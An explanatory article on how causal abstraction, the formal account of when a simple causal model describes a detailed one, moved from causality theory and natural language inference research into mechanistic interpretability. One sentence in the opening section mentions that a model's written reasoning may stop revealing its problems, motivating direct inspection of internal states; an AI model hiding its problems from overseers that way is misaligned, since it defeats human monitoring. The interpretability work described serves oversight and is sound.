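# How causal abstraction moved from linguistics and natural language processing into AI safety research

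## Causal models, neural networks and natural language inference

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. The detailed model might have a variable for every neuron in a neural network, while the simple one has only three or four variables. Theorists of causality developed the account in the second half of the 2010s, and researchers have since applied it to weather patterns, human brains and neural networks.

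Causal abstraction entered research on language through a narrow question about whether a neural network had learned how the word "not" affects an inference. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested this in a network that compares two sentences. They swapped the network's internal states between sentences and observed the effect on the output, but acknowledged that their method was "not yet formally grounded". Causal abstraction provided that grounding a year later. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, proposed the framework as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, which has close ties to AI safety.

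Three groups of researchers contributed to this. Theorists of causality, who work in fields including computer science, statistics and philosophy, study what causal claims mean and what evidence supports them. Interpretability researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the handling of human language by computers, have analysed language models since about 2016 and meet at the BlackboxNLP workshop and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Safety-motivated interpretability researchers, who usually call their field mechanistic interpretability, look inside networks to learn whether an AI system will behave as its developers intend. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish the NLP group from the safety group by professional networks and background, since their methods overlap heavily. One safety-motivated team, at the AI company Anthropic,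 now inspects a model's internal states directly, partly because the model's written reasoning may stop revealing its problems (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the variables that cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. Suppose that someone has pressed the igniter and put meat on the grill. Three variables then matter. The gas level and the flame each run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). With the gas on high, the equations are:

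- Gas level = 3
- Flame = Gas level
- Meat = Flame

Working down the list gives 3, 3 and 3: high gas, a high flame, well-done meat.

An intervention forces a variable to a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream of it. For instance, somebody might pour kerosene into the grill and light a low flame with a match, regardless of the gas level. In the model, "Flame = 1" replaces the second equation. The value for the meat becomes 1, which means rare. The gas level stays at 3 because the flame does not appear in its equation.

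The equals sign therefore works more like an assignment in a computer program than like equality in algebra. If the second equation were reversed to "Gas level = Flame", the same numbers would satisfy it, but the model would predict that lighting a low flame with kerosene turns the gas down.

Geiger and colleagues give the general definition in their 2023 paper. A causal model consists of a set of variables, a range of possible values for each variable X, and a mechanism F_X that computes the value of X from the values of the others. An intervention that sets X to x replaces F_X with a constant function that returns x, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, exactly one set of values satisfies all the mechanisms, both before and after the intervention. The model therefore determines what would have happened if X had been x, for any variable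 X and any of its possible values x.

### Observing and intervening

Someone who only watched the grill would see the flame and the gas level agree every time, but could not tell from this how a low kerosene flame would affect the gas level. Theorists of causality use different notation for observation and intervention. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when somebody makes X equal to x. Records of past cases are enough to estimate the first probability, but the second depends on which equations produced the records, and quite different equations can produce the same records.

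A toy case makes this exact. Let Z be 1 if a woman is in good general health and 0 if not, let X be 1 if she takes a certain drug, and let Y be 1 if her heart stays healthy. Here are two possible worlds:

- World A: X = Z and Y = Z. Healthy women take the drug, and their general health protects their hearts.
- World B: X = Z and Y = X. Healthy women take the drug, and the drug protects their hearts.

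Every record from either world shows three 1s or three 0s, so no number of records is enough to tell the worlds apart. But if somebody takes the drug away from a healthy woman, setting X to 0 when Z is 1, her heart stays healthy in world A but not in world B.

Medicine met this problem with hormone therapy after menopause, where a correlation poorly predicted what happened when doctors assigned the treatment. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* recounts a 1998 analysis that pooled many observational studies and found much less coronary heart disease among women who took the therapy, with a relative risk of 0.70 for oestrogen alone and 0.66 for oestrogen combined with progestin. In 2002 a randomised trial of the combined therapy in more than 16,000 women found more heart disease among those on the therapy, with a hazard ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63). A variable like Z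 may explain part of the difference, because women on hormone therapy tended to be better off and healthier and to exercise more, which *Coronary Artery Disease in Women* describes as "healthy user" bias. This is probably not the whole explanation. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* notes that researchers also blame the way the observational studies compared time on the therapy with time off it.

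A randomised trial is an attempt at an intervention. A coin flip, rather than wealth or health, decides who takes the drug. But a trial only compares groups. Each person either took the drug or did not, and nobody can observe the other outcome for that person. For this reason, "Causal Models", a chapter of the textbook *Integrated Inferences*, states that causal effects "need to be inferred, not measured".

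### A neural network as a causal model

A neural network transforms numbers one layer at a time. Each layer is a vector, or list, of numbers called activations. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) call each entry in the list a "neuron" in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. In the simplest networks, a neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. Training finds the weights. A network for language first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a vector.

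Geiger and colleagues include in the 2023 paper a network small enough to write out in full. It takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, has three neurons in its middle layer, and produces one output, z:

- y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- z = ½ (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

For the inputs 5 and 3, the middle activations are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. The network returns whichever input is larger.

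These four lines are also a structural causal model, because they define each variable as a function of the variables that feed into it. Interventions work as they did in the grill example. If we set y₁ to 0 and leave the inputs at 5 and 3, the other two middle neurons keep their values of 0 and 8, and the output falls from 5 to 4.

This also applies to large networks. Mueller and colleagues treat a network's entire computation as its full causal graph, with every component as a possible intermediate cause between input and output. BERT, the Google language model that Geiger, Richardson and Potts examined in 2020, computes twelve vectors, one per layer, for each word or piece of a word in its input. Each entry in each vector is a variable, so a sentence of ordinary length produces many thousands of variables. A researcher can read the value of any one, overwrite it, and let the network finish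 its computation.

Hardly any other science has subjects like this. A cardiologist cannot give a woman hormone therapy for five years, then rewind and withhold it. An economist cannot run last year again with a different interest rate. Biologists do intervene on living systems: Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, mention drugs that act on particular receptors, light that switches modified neurons on and off, and the removal of single genes. But no biologist can read and set every variable in a brain. With a network, a researcher can run the same input twice, change one activation the second time, and compare the two outputs. The outcome that would have stayed hypothetical in a medical trial is simply the second run. (Some networks include random steps, but a researcher can fix those too.)

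In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", in which the usual difficulty of unobserved causes does not arise. The 2023 paper similarly contrasts networks with "weather, brains, or economies" and concludes that researchers can hold claims about a network's structure to an unusually strict experimental standard.

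Even with complete access to a network, a researcher who finds information inside it still has to intervene to learn whether the network uses that information. If the middle layer of the small network had a fourth neuron that copied x₁ but had a weight of zero in the output, anyone could read x₁ exactly from that neuron. Yet setting the neuron to a million would not change the output.

Being able to inspect a network does not mean understanding it, either. Even with all four equations on the page, a reader has to do some work to see that they compute a maximum, and nobody can do that work by eye for a network with billions of weights. In a blog post for the Stanford AI Lab, members of the Stanford group called this "something of a paradox". Anyone with the code can trace each operation of a network but may still be unable to answer questions such as whether it treats groups fairly or is safe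 to deploy. An answer has to use far fewer variables than the network does and still be true of it.

### Natural language inference

The first networks that Geiger and his co-authors studied in this way performed natural language inference (NLI). In this task a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The standard labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, asked some 2,500 online workers to write hypotheses for photo captions, and showed them examples for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

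| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction |

The project produced 570,152 sentence pairs, about a hundred times as many as any comparable collection, and made it practical to train neural networks on the task. Inferences were based on everyday judgement. Workers had to write captions that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given "what you know about the world", so they could ignore the logical possibility that a field might be under a roof. When Bowman and colleagues collected four more judgements on about a tenth of the pairs, at least three of the five labels matched in 98% of cases, but all five matched in only 58%.

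Some patterns in the task, such as negation, are much more regular. For example, the premise "The three children are not holding plants" entails the hypothesis "The three children are not holding flowers", because flowers are plants. Swapping the two sentences makes the label neutral, because children who are not holding flowers could be holding ferns. Removing "not" from both sentences switches the two labels, because holding flowers entails holding plants, but holding plants does not entail holding flowers.

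Geiger and colleagues wrote this pattern down in 2020 as a short algorithm for pairs of sentences that differ in one word. Find out which of the two words is the more specific. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the answer. They credited the philosopher Thomas Icard with the observation that one can read an algorithm of this kind as a causal model, and here the model needs only three variables. Let R be 1 if the premise has the more specific word and 0 if the hypothesis has it. Let N be 1 if the sentences contain "not". Let L be 1 for entailment and 0 for neutral. Then

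L = |R − N|

For the children who are not holding plants, R is 0 and N is 1, so L is 1 and the hypothesis follows. If we intervene to set R to 1 and leave "not" in place, L becomes 0.

Given the same two sentences, BERT is also a causal model, with many thousands of variables, and it also outputs a label. The two models could agree on every pair of sentences but compute their labels differently. BERT might have memorised which pairs of words go with which label, and contain nothing that corresponds to R. To find out, a researcher has to intervene on both models and compare the results, which requires defining which intervention on BERT counts as setting R.

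## When one causal model is an abstraction of another

Theorists of causality faced the problem of matching interventions across two models well before anyone raised it for BERT. It arose with variables that summarise other variables, such as total cholesterol. Doctors often quote total cholesterol as one number, but it includes both low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. Any intervention on the total has to work by changing these or other parts.

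### Interventions with more than one effect

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, worked through an invented case in which each kind of cholesterol is either low or high. To put illustrative numbers on the levels, let HDL be 40 or 80 milligrams per decilitre, let LDL be 120 or 160, and ignore every other kind. Spirtes and Scheines supply two versions of the risk of heart disease:

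| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk, version 1 | Risk, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 160 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 120 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 160 | 200 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 80 | 160 | 240 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In version 1, "set total cholesterol to 200" has no single effect. A diet that reaches 200 with high HDL and low LDL leaves a person with a 0.1 risk of heart disease, while one that reaches it with low HDL and high LDL leaves a risk of 0.8. The average risk in the example's population is about 0.48, so the same instruction could help people a great deal or harm them. In the records, about 61% of people whose total happens to be 200 have heart disease, but that figure only reflects how common the two combinations are, so it can't be used as the effect of setting the total to 200.

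Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation. They point out that a randomised trial would not expose it, because the trial would produce one definite number with no sign that it depended on which diet the doctors had chosen. This seems to have happened in practice. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) reports that some diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that raising it reduced heart disease.

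In version 2, both combinations of HDL and LDL that total 200 give a heart disease risk of 0.3. Setting the total to 200 now has a definite effect on heart disease, even though it doesn't determine HDL and LDL individually. But a summary variable with a definite effect on one outcome can have an ambiguous effect on another. In the same example, HDL also causes a second disease, with a risk of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so setting the total to 200 has no definite effect on that disease in either version.

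### Learning macro-variables from data

One way to avoid ambiguity is to group the detailed states by their effects first, and let the groups define the summary. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, did this for images. The detailed variables, or micro-variables, are the pixels of an image I, and the outcome T is whether somebody who sees the image behaves in a certain way. Two images i and j belong to the same causal class when showing either one has the same effect:

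P(T | do(I = i)) = P(T | do(I = j))

The summary, or macro-variable, has one value for each class. In version 1 of the cholesterol example, the four combinations all have different risks, so the rule puts each in its own class and no simpler summary is available. In version 2, the rule gives three classes, one for each value of the total.

Sorting images by their effects would normally take an experiment on every image. Chalupka and his co-authors found a shortcut, which they illustrated with images of bars. In their example, a hidden factor puts a vertical bar into the image and separately makes a behaviour more likely. A horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely directly. Both bars therefore predict the behaviour, but only adding a horizontal bar changes how likely it is. Someone with only observational records would sort the images into four classes, according to which bars they contain,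 but the images form only two classes by effect, depending on whether they contain a horizontal bar.

Their Causal Coarsening Theorem shows that the causal classes are almost always unions of the classes a researcher finds in the records. (The exceptions have measure zero, which roughly means that they require an exact numerical coincidence.) One experiment per observed class is therefore enough to find the causal classes, so the bars need only four experiments, however many images there are. The team also trained a program to edit images to change the behaviour. Its edits failed almost 40% of the time at first, and about 6% of the time after twenty rounds of experiments.

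In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt learned the effect as well as the cause from data. They simulated 100 neurons, some of which responded to a horizontal bar with a pulse and to a vertical bar with a 30 Hz rhythm, each with probability 0.8. Like total cholesterol, "contains a vertical bar" fails as a cause because it groups together cases with different effects. An image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0.8 if it also has a horizontal bar, and never if it does not. The method does not guarantee that a system has useful macro-variables, since they may be barely coarser than the micro-variables.

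### Exact transformations

Chalupka and his co-authors looked for one cause and one effect. Rubenstein and colleagues compared whole models, with any number of variables on each level. Their definition uses two maps. The first, τ (tau), turns each state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model, for instance by adding HDL to LDL. The second, ω (omega), turns each intervention on the low-level model into an intervention on the high-level one. Write P_L[i] for the probabilities of the various low-level states after intervention i, and P_H for the same thing in the high-level model. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if

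τ(P_L[i]) = P_H[ω(i)] for every allowed intervention i.

The left side is a summary of what happens in the low-level model under the intervention, and the right side is what the high-level model predicts from the translated intervention.

For cholesterol, "HDL = 40 and LDL = 160" and "HDL = 80 and LDL = 120" both translate into "total = 200", and the high-level model can assign only one risk to that intervention. In version 1, that risk would have to be both 0.8 and 0.1, so no high-level model with total cholesterol as its only cause can satisfy the equation. In version 2, a risk of 0.3 satisfies the equation for both low-level interventions.

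Version 2 passes if the allowed interventions always set HDL and LDL together, but fails if they include setting HDL alone. Setting HDL alone to 80, for example, gives a total of 200 for people with low LDL and 240 for people with high LDL, and no intervention on the total produces that mixture. Rubenstein and colleagues therefore make the list of allowed interventions part of the model, and stress that their own examples would fail with longer lists.

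They add two conditions on ω. First, every high-level intervention needs at least one low-level counterpart, because otherwise the high-level model would make predictions about actions that nobody could carry out. Second, ω must preserve order, which means that if one low-level intervention does everything another does and more, the same must hold for their translations. Without the second condition, leaving the low-level system alone could count as intervening on the high-level one.

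Averages are a common kind of summary, and a theorem in the same paper identifies a case in which they are legitimate. Here is a small instance, without random noise. Let W₁ and W₂ be causes of Z₁ and Z₂:

- Z₁ = W₁ + 3W₂
- Z₂ = 2W₁

Setting W₁ and W₂ to 4 and 0 makes the Zs 4 and 8, which average 6. Setting them to 0 and 4 makes the Zs 12 and 0, which also average 6. In general, the average Z is three times the average W, because one extra unit of either W adds 3 to the sum of the Zs. If the coefficient of W₂ were 5 instead of 3, the second intervention would give an average of 10 while the first would still give 6, so "set the average W to 2" would be ambiguous.

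### Constructive abstraction

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) objected that exact transformations are too easy to find. One of their examples has two models, each with the variables X₁ and X₂. In the first model, X₁ causes X₂ through the equation X₂ = X₁, and the only allowed interventions set X₁. In the second model, the variables are causally unrelated, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. After any allowed intervention, X₁ and X₂ are equal in both models. Each model is therefore an exact transformation of the other, although only the first contains a causal link.

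The problem comes from choosing ω separately from τ. In this example, τ leaves every state unchanged, but ω pairs "set X₁" with "set X₁ and X₂". Probabilities cause a second problem. If only one background condition in each model has nonzero probability, and no interventions are allowed, then two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other.

Beckers and Halpern close the second loophole by requiring agreement under every background condition, meaning every combination of values that the model takes from outside. They close the first by deriving ω from τ. For each intervention, they use τ to translate all the low-level states compatible with it. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which Y equals y, the intervention counts as setting Y to y. If no Y and y fit, the intervention has no high-level counterpart. They also require every high-level state to be the translation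 of some low-level state, so that the high-level model cannot contain more detail than the low-level one.

With these changes, the requirement becomes

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every background condition u and every allowed intervention i. M_L(u, i) is the state that the low-level model ends up in, M_H is the same for the high-level model, and τ_U translates the background conditions. There are two routes from a low-level intervention to a high-level result. A researcher can carry out the intervention in the low-level model and summarise the outcome, or translate the intervention first and then run the high-level model. Both routes must lead to the same state. Mathematicians say that such routes commute, so this is the commuting condition.

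Beckers and Halpern's example of an election passes the test. It has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, each advertisement and the total number of votes in favour. The high-level model keeps the advertisements but replaces the votes with three group totals, and the overall total with the winner. Suppose the campaign runs only the first advertisement, and 20, 15 and 18 people in the three groups respond by voting in favour. On the first route, the low-level model produces 99 votes, which τ adds up to group totals of 20, 15 and 18, a win by 53 to 46. On the second route, the background conditions of the high-level model specify how many people in each group the advertisement persuades, and the model gives the same three totals and the same winner.

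Forcing voter 3 to vote in favour has no counterpart in the high-level model, because the total for that voter's group could still be anything from 1 to 33. Fixing all 33 votes in the group does have a counterpart, because it fixes the group's total.

In an example from mechanics, the high-level model fails to be an abstraction of the low-level one. The low-level model has an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, none of which affects the others. The high-level model has its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Suppose all three low-level variables start at 1, so that the energies are 0.5 and 9.81, and the mass is then set to 2. On the first route, the energies double to 1 and 19.62. On the second route, the intervention translates into doing nothing, because setting the mass alone rules out no combination of energies; a suitable velocity and height could still produce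 any of them. The high-level model therefore leaves the energies at 0.5 and 9.81, so the two routes give different results. The high-level model becomes acceptable if the allowed interventions must set mass, velocity and height all at once.

Having to choose a list of interventions with such care is unsatisfying. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a strong abstraction, in which the list consists of every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart. Every possible high-level intervention must also be the counterpart of at least one intervention on the list.

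Constructive abstraction also requires that the low-level variables divide into separate clusters, one for each high-level variable, and that τ compute each high-level variable from its own cluster alone. Some low-level variables may belong to no cluster, and the high-level model ignores them. The election meets this condition because 33 votes determine each group total and no vote counts towards two groups. The energies do not meet it, because the mass contributes to both.

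Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice, and it is the one researchers later applied to neural networks. They noted that all of Rubenstein and colleagues' examples of exact transformations satisfied it. They also conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, given a few minor technical conditions.

### Approximate abstraction

Few scientific models would pass an exact test. The ideal gas law, for instance, is slightly wrong about every real gas. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the climate of the equatorial Pacific as its main example. The low-level model has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points on a grid. A team led by Chalupka had earlier used such measurements to learn a high-level model with one variable for the wind and one for the temperature. One value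 of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño, the periodic warming of that ocean. The learned model was informative, but its predictions only approximated the outcomes.

Beckers and colleagues measure how far such a model falls short. They follow both routes of the commuting condition and take the distance d between the two results:

d( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

The error of the high-level model is the largest such distance over all background conditions and allowed interventions, with τ_U chosen to make that maximum as small as possible. If the error is at most α, the model is an α-approximate abstraction. When α is zero, this reduces to the exact definition. The researcher chooses d, and might count errors about height but ignore errors about gender.

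In the cholesterol example, the outcome is the risk itself, and the distance is the difference between two risks. In version 1, the best single prediction for a total of 200 is 0.45, halfway between 0.1 and 0.8, and it is wrong by 0.35 in both cases. Total cholesterol therefore gives a 0.35-approximate abstraction, which is too inaccurate to be of much use.

But the worst case may be too strict a standard. Setting a room to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will not do that. Beckers and colleagues therefore also allow each way of carrying out a high-level intervention to be weighted by its probability. If nine in ten diets that reach a total of 200 do so with low HDL and high LDL, a high-level model that predicts a risk of 0.8 is exactly right for nine diets and wrong by 0.7 for the tenth. Its expected error for that intervention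 is a low 0.07, as long as people keep to the usual diets.

A further theorem shows that if an approximate abstraction has the clustered form of a constructive one, changing the low-level model's equations, while keeping its variables, can always make the high-level model fit exactly. Changing the high-level model instead does not always work. In one counterexample, two high-level variables would each have to cause the other, which the theory rules out.

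### What the theorists asked and assumed

All of this work addresses when a coarse causal description is legitimate. Rubenstein and colleagues argue that a statement such as "raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful only if a model with those variables is an exact transformation of the underlying model. Beckers and Halpern ask when it is legitimate to explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires, given that a model of their neurons would be more detailed. The answers concern what is true of the two models, whether or not anyone could find it out. For example, Beckers and colleagues count rearranging the winds over the Pacific as a well-defined intervention, even though nobody can do it.

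The definitions of exact transformation and abstraction take as given a low-level model, a high-level model, a map τ between them and a list of allowed interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no criterion for choosing among the many exact transformations that one model may have. The methods in the work on macro-variables learn the map from data, but they need experiments and assume that the micro-variables are fine enough to distinguish states with different effects.

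This division of labour was reasonable for people who wanted to know what a correct abstraction would be. But a researcher with a trained network has the full low-level model, only a guess at the high-level model, and no map between them. Beckers and Halpern anticipated this application in their plans for future work, which mentioned AI systems for which a causal model is available but "too complicated for humans to understand".

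### Later versions of the theory

Some later work has broadened what counts as an intervention. Changing a few of the micro-variables in a cluster, such as five votes out of 33, alters how the macro-variable depends on its causes without fixing its value. As Zhang (2024) recounts in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, Massidda and colleagues extended abstraction in 2023 to "soft" interventions, which replace a variable's mechanism with another mechanism instead of a constant. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues later generalised this to arbitrary changes of mechanism.

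Other theorists have extended the idea beyond structural causal models. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) also defines constructive abstraction for models of potential outcomes, which describe what would happen to each person under each treatment without specifying equations. For example, several strengths of a treatment can be merged into a single value, "treated", if they all lead to the same outcomes. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) starts from probabilities and how interventions change them, again without equations. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the Causal Coarsening Theorem to continuous variables by dividing their values into bins.

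Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, use category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine, to unify many of these definitions. They treat a model as a way of answering queries, such as "what happens to the outputs if we set this variable?" An abstraction relates the queries of the two models, and its translation maps form a natural transformation, meaning that translating before answering a query gives the same result as translating afterwards. This generalizes the commuting condition and also covers models made of quantum circuits.

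In the general form, the map between the two models can run in either direction. Rubenstein and colleagues' ω runs upward, from a specific low-level intervention such as "HDL = 40 and LDL = 160" to a high-level one. Lorenz and Tull argue that it is often more fundamental to run downward, from a high-level variable to the cluster of low-level variables that a researcher has to set. They also define a stricter kind of constructive abstraction. The usual kind compares the two models' overall behavior after an intervention, while theirs also requires each high-level mechanism to match a specific arrangement of low-level mechanisms. It is an open question how often real examples meet this requirement, and Lorenz and Tull report no consensus on which of the many notions of abstraction suits which situation.

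## What linguists wanted to know, and what probes could not tell them

Applying these definitions to a trained network requires a high-level model to test. Linguists and logicians had spent decades building one for inference between sentences. It describes how words such as "not", "every" and "some" affect what can be inferred from a sentence, and it is precise enough to run as an algorithm.

### Monotonicity and natural logic

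"Dance" entails "move", because anyone who dances moves. Adding "not" reverses the inference, so "not move" entails "not dance". Linguists describe this pattern in terms of monotonicity. A position in a sentence is upward monotone if a true sentence stays true when the expression there is replaced with a more general one, and downward monotone if it stays true when the replacement is more specific.

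Many words besides "not" affect which inferences are valid. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) gives "at least 4" as an upward monotone expression, so "at least four dogs barked" entails "at least four animals barked". It gives "at most 3" as a downward monotone one, so "at most three animals barked" entails "at most three dogs barked". "At least 6 or at most 2" is neither. "Every" affects the noun and the verb phrase differently. "Every dog barks" entails "every poodle barks", which has a more specific noun, and "every dog makes a noise", which has a more general verb phrase.

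*Recent Progress on Monotonicity* (2014) says the clearest definition treats monotonicity as a property of functions. Here x ≤ y means that x entails y. A function f is upward monotone if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y), and downward monotone if x ≤ y implies f(y) ≤ f(x). Composing two downward monotone functions therefore gives an upward monotone one. For example, "dance" entails "move", and under two negations "it is false that Ana did not dance" still entails "it is false that Ana did not move".

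Reasoning of this kind works directly on the words of a sentence. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2014), the linguist George Lakoff set the goal in 1970 of describing valid reasoning without first translating sentences into logical symbols, and called this "natural logic". Logicians had reason to doubt it would get far. Van Benthem (2007), in *A Brief History of Natural Logic*, recalls an example that beginners in Amsterdam learned in the 1960s: all horses are animals, so all horse tails are animal tails. Modern logic could handle this inference, but traditional logic supposedly could not. Yet monotonicity handles it easily, because "tail of a ..." is an upward monotone position and "animal" is more general than "horse".

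In the 1980s van Benthem proposed a calculus for determining the monotonicity of each position in a sentence from the sentence's grammar, giving inference what van Benthem calls "a 'free ride' on syntax". Víctor Sánchez-Valencia developed the calculus in a 1991 Amsterdam thesis. In *Monotonicity in Natural Language Inference*, Moss (2019) describes later moving the calculus to a richer kind of grammar, which made it possible to try the ideas on the datasets that computer scientists use.

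At Stanford, MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*, turned the theory into a working system for natural language inference. Their system changes the premise into the hypothesis one edit at a time, finds the relation that each edit creates between two words, and works out what the rest of the sentence does to that relation. They also went beyond entailment. Two expressions can stand in seven relations:

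| Relation | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | They cover the same things |
| Entailment | crow, bird | The second covers more |
| Reverse entailment | bird, crow | The first covers more |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | No overlap, and together they cover everything |
| Alternation | cat, dog | No overlap, but they leave something out |
| Cover | animal, nonhuman | They overlap, and together they cover everything |
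| Independence | hungry, hippo | None of the above |

"Not" turns each relation into another in a fixed way. For example, "cat" and "dog" stand in alternation. Nothing is both, so everything is not a cat or not a dog, and a rabbit is neither. "Not a cat" and "not a dog" therefore stand in the relation of cover.

Icard and Moss (2014) surveyed this work and added a new formal calculus. Thomas Icard later pointed out that one can read the algorithm for "not" as a causal model. In 2017 he published *A Monotonicity Calculus and Its Completeness* with Moss and William Tune, and he then co-wrote the causal abstraction papers of 2021 and 2023.

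### Systematicity

Linguists wanted to know whether a network that got such inferences right did so for a general reason. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave this question its usual form in 1988. They observed that anyone who understands "the puppy loves Sandy" also understands "Sandy loves the puppy". They called this systematicity, and explained it by the mind's ability to recombine known parts according to known rules. They contrasted it with a lookup table, which stores an answer for each sentence separately and could easily contain one of these sentences without the other.

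Systematicity is therefore a claim about a system's internal workings as well as its answers. In *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization in Neural Natural Language Inference Models*, an early version of their paper on negation, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) require that a systematic model's behaviour be "intrinsically linked to modular internal structure". For negation, the network would need an internal state that plays the role of the variable R, whichever two words it is comparing. Such a network could handle "not holding plants" and "not holding flowers" without having seen those words after "not".

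### A hard test that is fair

The obvious test for systematicity is to withhold some combinations of words during training and see how the network handles them. But a network may fail such a test because the training data did not determine the right answer. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, wanted tests that ruled out this explanation for failure. Three of the four authors worked in Stanford's linguistics department.

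The answer to a problem can often be computed by applying functions step by step up a tree. "Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference" calls a training set for such a problem fair if a very simple learner can get every answer right from it. The learner knows the shape of the tree, sees the correct value at every step of each training example, and memorises what each function returned for each input. A training set that includes every input each function can receive is therefore fair.

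Their smallest example, put into words, uses sentences of the form "if A, then B", where B may contain "not". Such a sentence is false only when A is true and B is false.

| Training sentence | Value of B | Value of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| If true, then false | False | False |
| If true, then not false | True | True |
| If false, then not true | False | True |
| If false, then true | True | True |

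The learner can now evaluate all four of the other possible sentences. For example, "if true, then not true" is false, because the third row gives "not true" the value false and the first row gives "if true, then false" the value false. Without the third row, the learner would have no way to know what "not" does to "true", and we could infer little about the learner from a wrong answer.

By this standard, some published tests were unfair. One withheld from training every pair of sentences like "not all dogs bark" and "some dogs do not bark", which are logically equivalent. Those pairs were the only examples that could have shown how certain quantifiers interact.

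Geiger and his co-authors then built a much larger fair test, which later papers call Multiply Quantified NLI, or MQNLI. Every sentence follows one template: a quantifier, adjective and noun, an optional "does not", an adverb and verb, and another quantifier, adjective and noun. The adjectives and the adverb are optional too. One pair is:

- Premise: every tall kid happily kicks every rock
- Hypothesis: no tall kid does not kick some large rock

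The premise entails the hypothesis. If every tall kid kicks every rock, each of them kicks some large rock, so none of them fails to. (This needs large rocks to exist, and the dataset assumes that no phrase in it is empty.)

The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no", and each kind of noun, verb, adjective and adverb has 100 words. Words in matching positions are either identical or unrelated, so facts such as "poodles are dogs" don't help a network. All the difficulty comes from how the quantifiers, negations and modifiers interact. The template allows more than 10²⁶ pairs. A theorem prover assigned the labels, and since 98% of pairs were neutral, the team sampled equal numbers of each label.

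The tree for this task processes both sentences together. At the bottom it compares the words in each position, and further up it computes the relation between longer and longer phrases. For each of the 16 ordered pairs of quantifiers, a table shows how they change the relation computed below them. For example, "animal" and "dog" stand in reverse entailment, but putting "every" before "animal" and "some" before "dog" produces entailment, because what is true of every animal is true of some dog. A fair training set must include every relation that each table can take as input. The networks trained on a set of 500,000 sentence pairs that met this condition, with the correct relation given for the phrases inside each pair as well as for the whole sentences. They were tested on 10,000 new pairs.

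Each node in this tree computes its value from the nodes below it, which makes the tree a structural causal model. The dataset therefore came with a high-level model. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used simplified versions of that model as hypotheses about what a trained network does.

In 2019 the team could only compare scores. These are averages over five runs, and guessing would give about 33%:

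| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| Tree network, one sentence at a time | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| LSTM, one sentence at a time | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| LSTM with attention | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| Tree network, both sentences together | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| The same, with a more powerful way to combine phrases | 99.9% | 90.3% |

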